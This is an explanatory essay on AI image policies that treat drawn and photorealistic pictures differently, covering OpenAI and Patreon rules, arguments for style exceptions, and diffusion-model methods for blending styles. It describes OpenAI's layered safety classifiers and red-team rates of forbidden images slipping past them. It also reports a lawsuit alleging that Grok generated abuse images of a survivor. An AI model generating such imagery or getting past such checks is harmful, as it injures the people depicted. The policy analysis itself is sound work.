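# AI image policies that treat drawings and photorealistic pictures differently, and what happens when styles blend

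## Which policies make exceptions for style

AI image and video generators make new pictures or footage from a written description, an uploaded picture or both. The companies that run them and the websites where people post the results publish content policies, which are written rules on what a model or platform may produce or host. Most of these rules concern subjects, such as violence, nudity, fraud or real people. Some policies also contain style-based exceptions, clauses that permit a subject in drawn, painted or animated form but refuse or restrict it when the picture looks like a photograph.

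A picture is photorealistic if it looks to an ordinary viewer like a photograph or filmed footage. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report on ChatGPT's then-new image generator, uses the word in nearly the same sense, to mean that outputs can "have the appearance of a photograph". A picture is stylised if it visibly departs from that appearance, as drawings, paintings and cartoons do. Patreon, a website where fans pay creators for their work, has the fullest published wording for stylised works, saying that they "present as distinct artistic interpretations". A hybrid image has both stylised and photorealistic features, so that neither label clearly fits. None of the policies described below has a category for hybrids.

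### Where a generator applies its rules

Patreon judges finished works, but an image generator can act earlier, on the request, any image the user uploads, or the output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes these checks in the image generator that the company released in April 2026. Classifiers (programs that sort material into categories, here allowed and disallowed) check the request before it reaches the image model, and OpenAI refuses requests that they flag as violating policy. A "safety reasoning model" then checks all the text and pictures going into the image tool, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

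A checker can tell more about style at some of these points than at others. At the request stage, the checker has only the user's word that the result will be a cartoon. An uploaded picture has a style, but the result may not share it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the September 2026 successor, users can change the style of an image while keeping more of its details, and can start from a sketch. The checker can see what the model drew only in the output. A clause that depends on appearance can therefore be applied most reliably at the last check, after the generator has made the picture.

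OpenAI's own figures for Images 2.0 show that checks on requests and checks on images catch partly different violations. The company ran the model on prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke policy. The request checks caught 529 of the 685, the image checks caught 598, and together they caught 658, leaving 27 that neither caught. OpenAI pooled every policy area and did not separate drawn pictures from photographic ones, so these figures don't show how well the checks handle style.

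### OpenAI's exceptions, from Sora to ChatGPT Images 2.5

The clearest style-based exception in OpenAI's published texts dates from December 2024 and concerns Sora, its video generator. According to the *Sora System Card* (2024), the company's policy was to refuse realistic depictions of children but allow "fictitious images", such as cartoons, animations and sketches, as long as they were non-sexual. To apply this policy, OpenAI built a classifier that estimated whether a text or picture showed or mentioned someone under 18. If an uploaded picture contained such a person, OpenAI refused to animate it. If the user had only typed a description, the request could go ahead under much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content. OpenAI might therefore animate a pencil sketch of a child flying a kite, but would refuse a photograph of the same child.

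OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 5,000 images sorted by age (child or adult) and by appearance (realistic or fictitious). The examples suggest that "fictitious" meant drawn, whether or not the person existed. On that reading, a lifelike picture of an invented child counts as realistic, and a cartoon of a real child counts as fictitious. The test had no category for images that mix the two styles, and even on clearly drawn children the classifier was much less reliable than on realistic ones.

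OpenAI changed its rule with the GPT-4o image generator of March 2025. Users could not edit uploaded images of photorealistic children, the case where a real child is most likely to be involved, but the model could generate a photorealistic child from a text description, subject to the other safety rules. OpenAI enforced the upload restriction with a classifier that labeled each image as having no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. It applied the "child" label when a person's age was unclear or when the image showed both an adult and a child. OpenAI published no equivalent rule for images that were hard to classify as photorealistic or not.

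The same document contains a looser exception for violence. OpenAI generally allowed violence in "artistic, creative or fictional contexts" and aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent images "in certain contexts", which it did not list. The exception depends on both style and purpose, and it is unclear from the text which prevails when a photorealistic picture has an obviously fictional setting. OpenAI called the boundary between harmful graphic violence and creative or documentary violence challenging to draw.

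Sora 2 followed in September 2025, with a limit on "image uploads that feature a photorealistic person". OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists this limit among several launch restrictions. OpenAI also refused video uploads of any style and did not support text requests for videos of public figures. It blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through cameo, a feature that let users lend out their own likeness. The limit on photorealistic uploads looks like a quick first test for the presence of a real person. It also caught lifelike portraits of invented people, and it missed cartoons of real people, which the separate block on real people then had to catch.

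Within six months, OpenAI dropped that test, which depended on how a person looked, and replaced it with one based on consent. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on March 23, let users upload pictures of people if they attested that they had those people's consent and the rights to the picture. It set tighter limits on what users could make from pictures of children and young-looking people. OpenAI closed Sora about a month later, on April 26, 2026. The Sora clauses are still the clearest examples of a style-based exception, but they no longer govern any product.

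OpenAI's current policy has to be inferred from its 2026 documents, in which style plays a much smaller part. The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 both identify "heightened realism" as the new danger, because it makes deepfakes (fabricated pictures of real people, places or events) more convincing. Neither card includes an exception for drawings of content that OpenAI refuses in photographic form. The later card's categories are based on harm: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, wrongdoing, and a remaining group that includes religious figures and compromising depictions of real people. OpenAI also reported that it had moved its evaluations from matching images against a list of categories to a "more outcome-based" judgement of real risk.

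This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because neither card reproduces the policy text that the safety reasoning model applies, and that text could well take style into account. In both cards, OpenAI neither repeats nor withdraws the 2025 rule on editing pictures of photorealistic children. In OpenAI's tests, 1.09 percent of hostile prompts got a forbidden picture past the safeguards of the main 2.5 model, against 1.64 percent for Images 2.0, but OpenAI broke the results down only by subject, so they don't show whether style made a difference. OpenAI no longer advertises that its image generator treats drawn and photographic pictures differently, but outsiders can't tell from the cards whether it does.

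One explicit reference to photographic appearance remains, in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which have been in force since November 20. They forbid using a person's likeness without consent, "including their photorealistic image or voice", in ways that "could confuse authenticity". The word "including" makes photorealism only an example. In practice, the test is whether the picture could mislead people about what is genuine. A fake courtroom sketch passed off as a record of a real hearing could fail that test even though it is a drawing, while a photorealistic picture of a mayor riding a dinosaur would probably pass.

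### Patreon's two lists

Patreon, by contrast, spells out its style distinction in detail. It sorts accounts into "Safe for All Audiences" and "Adult/18+". Pages in the first category may show AI-generated people, however lifelike, provided there is no nudity, sexual activity or similar material. On adult pages, Patreon allows AI-generated figures if they are "illustrated/animated", but allows "hyperrealistic" ones only if they depict real people who have documented their explicit consent.

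An earlier Patreon notice, *A mid-year update from our Policy team*, excluded AI- or computer-generated pornography that "looks human or lifelike". In July 2024 the company proposed the present split. It also proposed replacing the term "photorealistic" with "hyperrealistic" and listed features for telling hyperrealistic works from illustrations. Patreon's *Mid-year 2024 developments from the Policy Team* (2024) described those features as illustrative, not exhaustive. The company adopted the rule that September, and Patreon's *Mid-year 2024 policy updates, shaped by your feedback* (2024) extended the same criteria beyond adult content to its sections on teen safety and on violent and graphic works. The rule is still in the company's help pages, and the guideline changes that Patreon (2026) proposed in July concern hate speech, harassment and inauthentic behaviour.

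Patreon attributes the distinction partly to its payment partners, whose requirements it must meet for creators to be paid. Those requirements help to explain why its adult-content rule allows photorealistic people only when they are real, since only a real person can sign a consent form. OpenAI used almost the same visual test for Sora 2, but it restricted photorealistic people because they might be real. A photorealistic adult who does not exist is therefore the one figure for whom a Patreon creator has no way to comply, while Sora 2's restrictions on real people did not prohibit such a figure in a video made from text.

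### Where drawing a subject makes no difference

These exceptions do not extend to sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's 2024 allowance for drawn children covered only non-sexual pictures, and the same document prohibited using Sora for sexual content involving minors, with no exemption for animation. OpenAI's current policies also make no style exception. They forbid sexualising children and forbid child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "whether or not any portion is AI generated". OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) also classes written stories that sexualise minors as violations.

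Patreon closed the same gap with a rule for illustrated works. *Q4 2025 policy updates, now finalized with your input* (2026) requires that viewers be able to interpret the subjects of animated or illustrated adult works "unmistakably" as adults. Patreon's reviewers consider physical features, the title and tags, and objects or settings associated with childhood. The same update banned "synthetic" intimate imagery, which it defined as AI-generated or manipulated pictures that make it appear that a real person was in a sexual situation that never occurred. That definition doesn't mention style, although "make it appear" leaves some room to argue that it excludes obvious cartoons.

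Unlike OpenAI and Patreon, YouTube has chosen not to make exceptions for style in its rules on similar material. Its *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* applies to "real-world, dramatized, illustrated, and animated content" alike.

### Four test images

Four invented pictures show how the published criteria apply to particular cases. Everyone in them is a clothed adult doing something ordinary, so the only difficulty is classifying the style.

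- **Image A** shows an invented adult in photographic style, waiting for a bus.
- **Image B** is a flat cartoon of a named politician giving a speech.
- **Image C** shows a recognisable private person with cartoon proportions and photographic skin: the head and eyes are far too large, but the pores and fine lines are those of a photograph.
- **Image D** places a photographic politician in a painted street scene.

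Patreon's help page lists two features for illustrated or animated works and four for hyperrealistic ones. The table shows how all six apply to each picture.

| Patreon's feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Illustrated/animated:* stylised, exaggerated or distorted features | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Illustrated/animated:* flat or painterly appearance | No | Yes | No | Street only |
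| *Hyperrealistic:* three-dimensional composition | Yes | No | Yes, in the figure | Yes, in the figure |
| *Hyperrealistic:* anatomical consistency with a human | Yes | Arguably | Arguably | Yes |
| *Hyperrealistic:* natural lighting and movement | Yes | No | Yes, on the skin | Yes, in the figure |
| *Hyperrealistic:* detailed texture | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in the figure |

Image A has all four hyperrealistic features and neither of the others. Image B is nearly as simple, except for its anatomy. Patreon treats a figure as consistent with a human if it is not, for instance, part robot or part animal. A cartoon politician is neither, so judging by those examples alone, even B has one hyperrealistic feature. The wording that Patreon proposed in July 2024 was stricter, since it described hyperrealistic people as "anatomically possible", and few caricatures would meet that description.

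Image D as a whole is a hybrid, but the sensible classification under Patreon's rule is hyperrealistic. The rule concerns depictions of people, and the person in D is entirely photographic. The painted street could count against this classification only under composition, where Patreon gives intricate backgrounds as an example, and a painted background can be intricate too.

C cannot be resolved that way, because the conflicting features belong to the same face. The enlarged head and eyes are exaggerated features from the illustrated list, and the pores and fine lines are detailed texture from the hyperrealistic one. Anatomy could fit either list, depending on whether one follows the current examples or the 2024 wording. A reviewer who counts features would probably call C hyperrealistic, since it has three or perhaps all four of the hyperrealistic features and only one of the two illustrated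 ones. A reviewer who starts from Patreon's general description would probably call it illustrated, because hyperrealistic figures are supposed to mimic a real human closely and no human has those proportions. Patreon does not rank the features or require a minimum number of them. It says only that illustrated works "may have" theirs and hyperrealistic works "typically include" theirs, so a conscientious reviewer could reach either conclusion.

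If C is classified as hyperrealistic, a creator with an adult page needs the documented consent of the person shown, but if it is classified as illustrated, the AI rule requires none. The separate ban on synthetic intimate imagery still prohibits sexual depictions of that person in either case. It is also unclear when the AI rule applies. The help page describes it as covering AI-generated depictions of people on adult pages, which taken literally includes a clothed figure like C, whereas the September 2024 announcement described it as covering adult works.

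OpenAI's rules sort the same pictures differently. Sora 2's upload limit would have blocked A and D. It would have allowed B, though the rules on real people would still have applied to the politician. The result for C would have depended on whether a classifier gave more weight to the skin or the proportions. Under the current usage policies, the difficult case is D instead of C. A uses no real person's likeness, and hardly anyone would mistake B or C for a genuine record. The painted street in D shows that the picture is artificial, but a viewer could still believe that the politician had posed for the photograph in the middle of it.

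## Why drawings are treated differently from photographs

OpenAI and Patreon have explained more about where they separate drawn pictures from photographic ones than about why. Each of the five main arguments for separating them connects a picture's style to another concern, such as deception or a missing consent form, and is only as strong as that connection.

### Photographs as records

People usually take a photograph, but not a drawing, as a record of something that happened in front of a camera. They give the same trust to a generated picture that looks like a photograph. A photorealistic picture of an event that never happened can therefore mislead people into acting on it, while a drawing of the same event probably would not.

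The philosopher Kendall Walton traced this trust to how photographs are made. If the scene had looked different, the photograph would have looked different too, whereas a painting shows what the painter chose to put in. As Cohen and Meskin note in *On the Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), Walton uses this difference to explain why people readily treat photographs, but not paintings or drawings, as evidence. Cohen and Meskin reject his further claim that photographs are "transparent", meaning that viewers literally see the subject through them, but agree that his theory captures something important. Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), adds that recordings help to keep people honest because they can expose a false account of what happened. A sketch is unlikely to have the same effect.

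A generated picture can look like a photograph without recording a real scene. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which such pictures circulated as news, including pictures of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023 and of aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport.

Still, many photorealistic pictures mislead nobody about anything important. A lifelike picture of an invented mountain valley harms no one. But not all pictures without people are safe. In July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that generated satellite images of real places from typed requests, and withdrew it a day later. Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, reports that NPR easily produced images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol under flood water. According to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor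 after deepfake outcry* (2026), Google pointed out that the images carried watermarks and that other people couldn't see them in the main version of Google Earth. But users had already shared screenshots. Unlike the valley, these places exist, and a fire or flood there would be major news.

The subject can be much more ordinary. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) mentions customers who allegedly got refunds by sending sellers AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods.

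A false record also does not have to look like a photograph. Wu and colleagues point out that generators now render text well enough to produce plausible invoices, official notices and payment screenshots. A fake payment screenshot causes harm when an accounts department accepts it as proof of payment without checking the transaction. The screenshot is neither a drawing nor a photograph in the ordinary sense, so a policy that distinguishes only between those two does little to address it.

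People's trust in photographs may not last. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reported a warning that people might come to see video and audio as they see drawings, as subjective versions of events. That would weaken the argument for treating lifelike pictures more strictly, but only because photographs would have lost much of their value as evidence. Cheng (2026) is less worried, at least about trials, and argues in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* that courts do not need new authentication rules for deepfakes. But most people who come across a picture online cannot question the person offering it, as a court can question a witness. The alarm over Google Earth suggests that, for now, people still expect others to believe what looks like a photograph.

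### A real person's likeness

A second argument is that photorealistic pictures can harm the people they depict. Viewers may mistake a photorealistic picture of an identifiable person for a real photograph and believe that the person did what it shows, and the person may lose a job or a friend as a result. A cartoon cannot do this kind of damage because nobody mistakes it for a photograph.

A drawing can also cause harm that doesn't depend on deception. A cartoon mocking a pupil's appearance can humiliate the pupil even if everyone at the school knows that a classmate drew it. The argument that drawings deceive less therefore doesn't show that they harm less.

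In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, the philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that the central wrong of a deepfake is the lack of permission, not deception. He compares a deepfake to a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B £50, and B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly that amount. B receives only what A owed, but has still wronged A, because the payment was A's to authorise. In the same way, Kirkpatrick argues, people have a right to decide whether others may use their face and voice to generate new performances. With a watermark, viewers can know that a deepfake is fake, but the person depicted still hasn't given permission.

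Kirkpatrick argues that this right requires consent for simulating a person but not for depicting one, so it doesn't rule out portraits and political cartoons. An animator who caricatures a politician is depicting the politician, interpreting them through the animator's own skill and perception. A deepfake program simulates the politician by processing data about their face to manufacture a performance.

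Kirkpatrick's distinction between depiction and simulation depends largely on how someone made the picture, so it gives only limited support to exceptions based on style. One of Kirkpatrick's examples of permissible depiction is a realistic oil painting based on a public photograph of a celebrity. A cartoon of a politician made by an AI generator is harder to classify. It isn't presented as a record of something the politician did, which counts in favour of calling it depiction. But no artist drew it, and the generator may have processed photographs of the politician's face, which makes it more like simulation. Kirkpatrick discusses only an animator's cartoon, so it is unclear how the theory applies to Image B, the flat cartoon of a named politician, if a generator made it.

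Kirkpatrick also concedes that some readers won't share the theory's underlying intuition that a deepfake wrongs its subject even if nobody else ever sees it. Most real disputes do not depend on that intuition, because somebody has shared the picture. Research on victims also puts consent first. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) defines sexualised deepfake abuse as creating or distributing such imagery without consent, or threatening to. The definition covers both altered and wholly fabricated pictures and sets no minimum level of realism, although the word "deepfake" usually implies a good deal of it.

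### Real victims among invented ones

The third argument applies to CSAM. Investigators who find it need to know whether it shows a real child who may still be in danger. If generated pictures are indistinguishable from photographs, investigators may spend time looking for children who don't exist, or dismiss a real child as invented. A suspect could also claim that a genuine photograph came from a generator. This confusion, which obvious drawings don't cause, is an additional reason to prohibit photorealistic material even when it shows no real child.

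How much this reason matters depends on how often investigators face such doubts and how quickly they can resolve them. In any case, it supports treating photorealistic pictures more strictly, but it doesn't support permitting drawn ones. OpenAI and Patreon prohibit sexual depictions of minors in any style, so this argument does little to explain the exceptions they do make.

It also assumes that a drawn or invented figure has no real victim behind it. Nina Jankowicz, an advocate who has been a victim of deepfake sexual abuse, disputes this in *When "Virtual" Abuse Has Real Victims* (2026). She objects to the weight that United States courts give to whether an image depicts a real child. Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 suspected instances of CSAM in a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Jankowicz therefore argues that real children were harmed to make material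 the model learned from, even if its output shows nobody in particular. The article also discusses a lawsuit in which a survivor of childhood abuse alleges that xAI's model Grok has generated new abuse images of her.

The Stanford finding concerns one dataset, so it doesn't establish Jankowicz's broader suggestion that every generator learned from such material. But where a model did learn from it, the claim applies equally to the model's photorealistic pictures and its cartoons.

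A drawing can also be linked more directly to a real person. If someone uploads a holiday photograph and asks for a cartoon version, the result still shows the same person, perhaps in the same pose and clothes. People who know that person may recognise them at once, while a moderator who sees only the cartoon may not know it was made from a photograph.

### What it would cost to restrict drawings

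The fourth argument is that drawings are valuable. People have long used them for satire, art and children's stories, and much of that work needs subjects that image generators restrict. A political cartoonist has to show politicians, often unflatteringly, and a picture book about a first day at school has to show children. If drawings are also less deceptive than photographs, restricting both equally would limit more expression in drawings while preventing less harm.

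The expressive value of drawings is the best argument for leniency toward them, but it applies to drawings in general. A particular drawing may have little expressive value and hurt someone badly. Photographic styles also have satirical uses, such as photomontage, and a photorealistic picture of a mayor riding a dinosaur may make its point as well as a cartoon of the same scene.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, made a broader case for expression when the company launched GPT-4o image generation. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) describes a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards "preventing real-world harm". Jang thinks developers tend to overlook what is lost when a model refuses a request. They may ask whether anyone needs better memes when the same memes could hurt people, which means small everyday pleasures have to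 be justified against hypothetical worst cases.

Jang gives several examples of how OpenAI applied this approach:

- **Public figures:** Jang acknowledged that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can conflict. Instead of judging who was important enough to protect, OpenAI set up a list that let people opt out of depiction.
- **Appearance:** the model had previously refused requests to make someone look heavier or to make their eyes "look more Asian". Jang worried that such refusals implied that these features were offensive.
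- **Hate symbols:** OpenAI decided against a complete ban, because the symbols also appear in educational and cultural work.
- **Minors:** the company chose stronger protections whenever a decision involved people under 18.

The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that political pressure for looser moderation also played a part, as did competition from xAI's Grok 3, which placed almost no restrictions on images.

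Jang's account never mentions drawn or photorealistic style. Yet OpenAI's rule against editing pictures of photorealistic children applied to the same generator, so style was part of its policy. OpenAI most likely used style as one way to prevent harm. The opt-out list, by contrast, lets people refuse to be depicted in any style. It suits politicians better than private individuals, who may never find out that someone has made a picture of them.

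### Payment companies

The last argument is commercial. Patreon requires documented consent for photorealistic figures on adult pages but not for illustrated ones, partly because of payment companies' requirements.

This may fully explain why Patreon keeps the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is good. If the payment companies worry that a lifelike figure might be a real person who never agreed to appear, they are relying on the argument about likeness, and the rule has the same weaknesses as that argument. If they worry mainly about their reputations, the rule could change whenever they reconsider what might embarrass them, even if the pictures are no more or less harmful than before.

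### Style as a proxy

In all these arguments, style is a proxy, an easily observed stand-in for the harm that a policy is meant to prevent. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains how such proxies go wrong in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), where he treats a rule as a generalisation with a purpose behind it. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. But some 15-year-olds would drive responsibly, so the rule is over-inclusive, meaning it applies to cases that do not involve the problem. It is also under-inclusive, meaning it misses cases that do, since some adults drive recklessly.

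Restrictions on photorealistic pictures cover some harmless images, such as an invented mountain valley or an invented commuter, and miss some harmful ones, such as a humiliating cartoon or a fake payment screenshot. Policymakers who exempt drawings knowingly let some harmful ones through in order to allow a great many harmless ones.

That isn't enough to condemn the exception. In a review of Schauer's book on the subject, the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew notes that he did not regard rules as defective for being over- or under-inclusive. For Schauer, a generalisation becomes "entrenched", and so a rule, only when people follow it even where it fails to serve its purpose. A moderator who refuses a seemingly harmless picture because the policy restricts photorealistic people is following a rule, while one who ignores style whenever a picture seems harmless is using style as a rule of thumb.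 Patreon's rule on adult pages is entrenched in this sense, since creators cannot escape it by proving that a lifelike figure is invented.

Schauer also noticed that one kind of error is easier to correct than the other. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign can admit a well-behaved guide dog without seeming to claim much new authority. Using the same sign to turn away a customer's pig seems a bigger step, because the sign covers only dogs. Schauer cautioned that this impression depends on which mistakes one thinks are worse. Even so, a moderator can probably excuse a harmless photorealistic landscape more easily than block a cruel cartoon that the published policy appears to allow. In Sora 2, OpenAI addressed this problem with a separate block on real people.

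Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, go further and defend regulation by proxy. One of their examples is a New York law that made it a crime to sell magazines without covers. Retailers could claim a refund on unsold copies by returning only the covers, so a coverless magazine on sale was usually part of a fraud. The state's highest court struck the law down in 1961 because some sellers might be innocent. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the court was wrong. They point out that even breaking a speed limit is an imperfect indicator of dangerous driving. They argue that lawmakers should compare how often a rule errs in each direction and how much damage those errors do.

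They accept that a proxy can introduce an extra source of error. If 99 percent of people who sell coverless magazines are committing fraud, and a court is 99 percent sure that the defendant sold one, the chance of convicting someone who committed no fraud is almost 2 percent (1 − 0.99 × 0.99).

The same calculation applies to a style-based restriction, but the result could be much worse. Suppose that 95 of every 100 pictures a classifier flags as photorealistic really are, and that 60 percent of those are harmful. If the five wrongly flagged pictures are all harmless, only 57 of the 100 flagged pictures are harmful (0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57). These figures are invented, but they show why a better style classifier may not help much, since even a perfect one would raise the number only to 60.

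Two parts of Schauer and Zeckhauser's defence apply less well to image generators than to magazines. The first is that people who have notice of a rule can avoid breaking it. A shopkeeper can easily see whether a magazine has a cover, but the maker of a hybrid such as Image C cannot tell from Patreon's criteria how a reviewer will classify it.

The second is the causal connection between the proxy and the problem. Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that people are more comfortable with an indicator when the wrong often produces it, as a murder may leave a smoking gun. Photographic appearance used to be this kind of indicator, because a picture of a person usually looked lifelike only if a real person had stood in front of a camera. Generators can now produce the same appearance without a real person, so it is much weaker evidence that a picture shows one.

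### The reasons applied to the four images

The table shows how far each reason applies to the four test images. Only the fourth row gives a reason to allow a picture.

| Reason | A: invented adult at a bus stop | B: flat cartoon of a politician | C: private person, cartoon proportions, photographic skin | D: photographic politician in a painted street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could pass as a record of a real event | Yes, but of nothing important | No | Unlikely, given the proportions | Partly: viewers may think the politician posed |
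| Could pass as a real picture of an identifiable person | Only by accidental resemblance | No | Unlikely | Yes, in the figure |
| Could hide real victims or burden investigators | No | No | No | No |
| Restricting it would cost expression | A little | A lot, as political satire | Some, as caricature | Some, as photomontage |
| Payment rules would require consent on an adult page | Yes, but nobody exists to give it | No | Depends on how a reviewer classifies it | Yes, from the politician |

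For B, the reasons and the style-based exception lead to the same result, since there is much to be said for the picture and almost nothing against it. They also match fairly well for D, because its photographic part is the part that could mislead. A is the clearest case of over-inclusion, since it is the most photographic of the four pictures and probably the least harmful.

C is harder to judge. Its proportions make deception unlikely, so the first two reasons hardly apply. But the person in it is recognisable, has no public role to satirise, and may hate what someone has done to their face. C may well be the worst of the four for the person depicted, and this has little to do with whether the skin looks drawn or photographed.

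## How image generators blend styles

Image C has cartoon proportions and photorealistic skin. Generators can make such pictures easily because they represent style as a large set of numbers, which software can change by any amount. Researchers have used this to build sliders that can move a picture any distance from one style towards another. The sliders are still uneven, but they already produce pictures that do not fit well in either category of a two-category policy.

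### From noise to a picture

The sliders described here work on diffusion models, a common type of image generator. To train one, engineers gradually add random noise to a picture until nothing of the picture is left. A neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values called weights, learns to reverse the process. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical tutorial, sums up the idea as "noise in, data out".

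Reimann, Buchheim and Döllner (2026), in *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the steps. An encoder first compresses the picture into a shorter set of numbers, called a latent. The training program adds noise ε to the latent and gives the network the noisy result z_t, the step number t and a text description c of the picture. The network estimates the noise, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error:

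‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. To make a picture, the generator starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. The experiments described below used 8 to 30 of these steps. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

Newer models, such as FLUX and Qwen-Image, learn to estimate the direction from the picture to the noise instead of the noise itself. During training, the network receives a mix of a clean latent z and noise ε, (1 − t)z + tε, and estimates ε − z. To generate a picture, the model follows the estimated direction backwards.

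Style enters this process at several points. The training pictures come in many styles, with text to match, so the network makes different estimates for a watercolour and a photograph. Most generators then exaggerate the effect of the text. At each step the network makes one estimate with the description and one without, and the generator combines them:

ε(without) + w × [ε(with) − ε(without)]

A higher guidance scale w pushes the picture harder towards the description, including any style it mentions. Wu and Summa note in *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) that the early generation steps mainly settle the layout, while the later ones refine texture and style.

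An image made this way doesn't have to belong to a single style, because the numbers the network produces at each step can lie between those that would lead to a photograph and those that would lead to a cartoon.

### Setting the strength

Style strength is a number, written as a in the formulas below, that sets how far a generator moves an image from one style towards another. The starting style is a = 0 and the other style is a = 1.

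The oldest method is to mix two internal representations. If z0 is the latent of a photographic portrait and z1 is the latent of a cartoon version, the mixture is

z(a) = (1 − a)z0 + a·z1

At a = 0.25, every number in the mixture is three quarters photograph and one quarter cartoon.

This simple average goes wrong if the two latents are the pure noise from which the generator makes each picture. Averaging two independent sets of noise partly cancels them out. At the halfway point, the variance of each number is ¼ + ¼ = ½ of what it should be, so the noise is about 29 percent too weak, and the network was never trained on such weak noise at the first step. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) proves that, in high dimensions, straight-line mixing distorts the noise in this way and "spherical" mixing does not. Spherical mixing uses the weights cos(90° × a) and sin(90° × a), whose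 squares always add up to 1. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) uses straight-line mixing for a code that captures the picture's meaning and spherical mixing for the remaining noise.

Neither method guarantees that the image will change evenly. *Smooth Diffusion* (2023) reports large visual fluctuations when Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, moves between two latents, the arrays of numbers it turns into images. In *Interpolating between Images with Diffusion Models* (2023), colour and brightness changed at a steady rate, but style could change very quickly near the start and end of the sequence. In one example, realistic eyes turned into cartoon eyes almost at once.

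Another method leaves the latents alone and alters the network. Engineers train a correction to the weights, using pictures in the desired style, and then apply as much of it as they want:

W(a) = W + a·ΔW, where ΔW = BA

W is one of the network's tables of weights, and the correction to it is the product of two much thinner tables, B and A. A table of 3,000 by 3,000 weights contains 9 million numbers, but if B and A are 16 numbers wide, the correction needs only 96,000. Engineers call this low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to divide a generator's knowledge of artistic styles into 64 sliders, which users can scale and combine.

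Applying the correction at half strength rarely produces half the change, because the correction acts in many layers of the network and each layer works on the output of the one before. In a simplified example, suppose that a signal passes through 20 layers and that the full correction makes each layer amplify it by 10 percent. The signal grows 6.7-fold at full strength (1.1^20) but only 2.7-fold at half strength (1.05^20), so the slider's midpoint produces about 29 percent of the full change. Real networks are far less regular. Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) found in *SliderEdit++* that long training can make a correction act like "a hard switch rather than a gentle dial".

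The most direct solution is to train a model that takes the strength of the edit as an input, along with the picture and the instruction. The model can then learn what a 30 percent edit should look like, instead of the result being determined by arithmetic in its layers.

### Three recent systems

Parihar, Patashnik and colleagues built a model of this kind in *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025). Their main difficulty was the lack of training data showing real pictures edited to 17, 33 or 50 percent, so they made their own. For each of 110,000 pictures, they had one AI model write an editing instruction, a second carry out the edit in full, and a third fill in five intermediate versions. They discarded failed edits and uneven sequences, which left about 64,000, and used these to train a small add-on that converts the instruction and the edit strength into adjustments inside an existing image editor.

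They tested the system on 540 images and measured how far each sequence strayed from a direct route. For three successive pictures, the measure is

[d(1,2) + d(2,3) − d(1,3)] / d(1,3)

where d estimates how different two pictures look. A score of 0 means no detour. Kontinuous Kontext scored 0.33, against 0.37 for two systems that morph one picture into another and 0.85 for a video model that filled in the frames between them. In a study with 20 participants, it also beat every rival on smoothness, realism, faithfulness to the instruction and overall quality. The add-on did need to know the instruction. Without it the score worsened to 1.09, because different edits need different adjustments at the same strength. Nor could users push the system past its training range. At strengths above 1, it usually repeated the full edit or produced a weaker one.

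The score of 0.33 measures how direct the route is, not how evenly the pictures are spaced along it. If the three distances are 0.1, 1.9 and 2.0, the score is a perfect 0, even though nearly all the change happens in the second step. *FlowSlider* (2026) uses the same measure and adds another that checks whether each increase in strength moves the picture further from the original and closer to the request.

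Wu and Summa changed neither the latents nor the weights. Their add-on adjusts the network's intermediate results while it works, by adding

s × f(t) × (γ·h + β)

to the output of selected layers. Here h is the layer's own output on a standard scale, and the add-on learns the adjustments γ and β from about 250 examples of a style. The factor f(t) stays small in the early steps, which protects the layout, and s is the strength. At s = 0 the generator behaves exactly as it did before.

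The researchers tested four styles: Art Nouveau, Impressionism, Renaissance painting and ukiyo-e, the Japanese tradition of woodblock prints. They measured style shift as how much closer each adjusted picture was to reference works in the style than the unadjusted picture was. In all four styles, every increase in strength raised the measured shift. When they ran the same test on an ordinary LoRA, the shift fell again at high settings and the content deteriorated, which they call "style collapse".

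This is good evidence that a single number can control style in a consistent direction, but not that equal increases in that number change the style equally. For Art Nouveau, three equal increases in strength raised the shift by 0.0125, 0.0115 and 0.0209. The scores also appear to be averages over many pictures, so individual pictures may have changed less consistently. Software did all the judging. Wu and Summa acknowledge that they ran no human evaluation and that their result may not carry over to attributes other than style.

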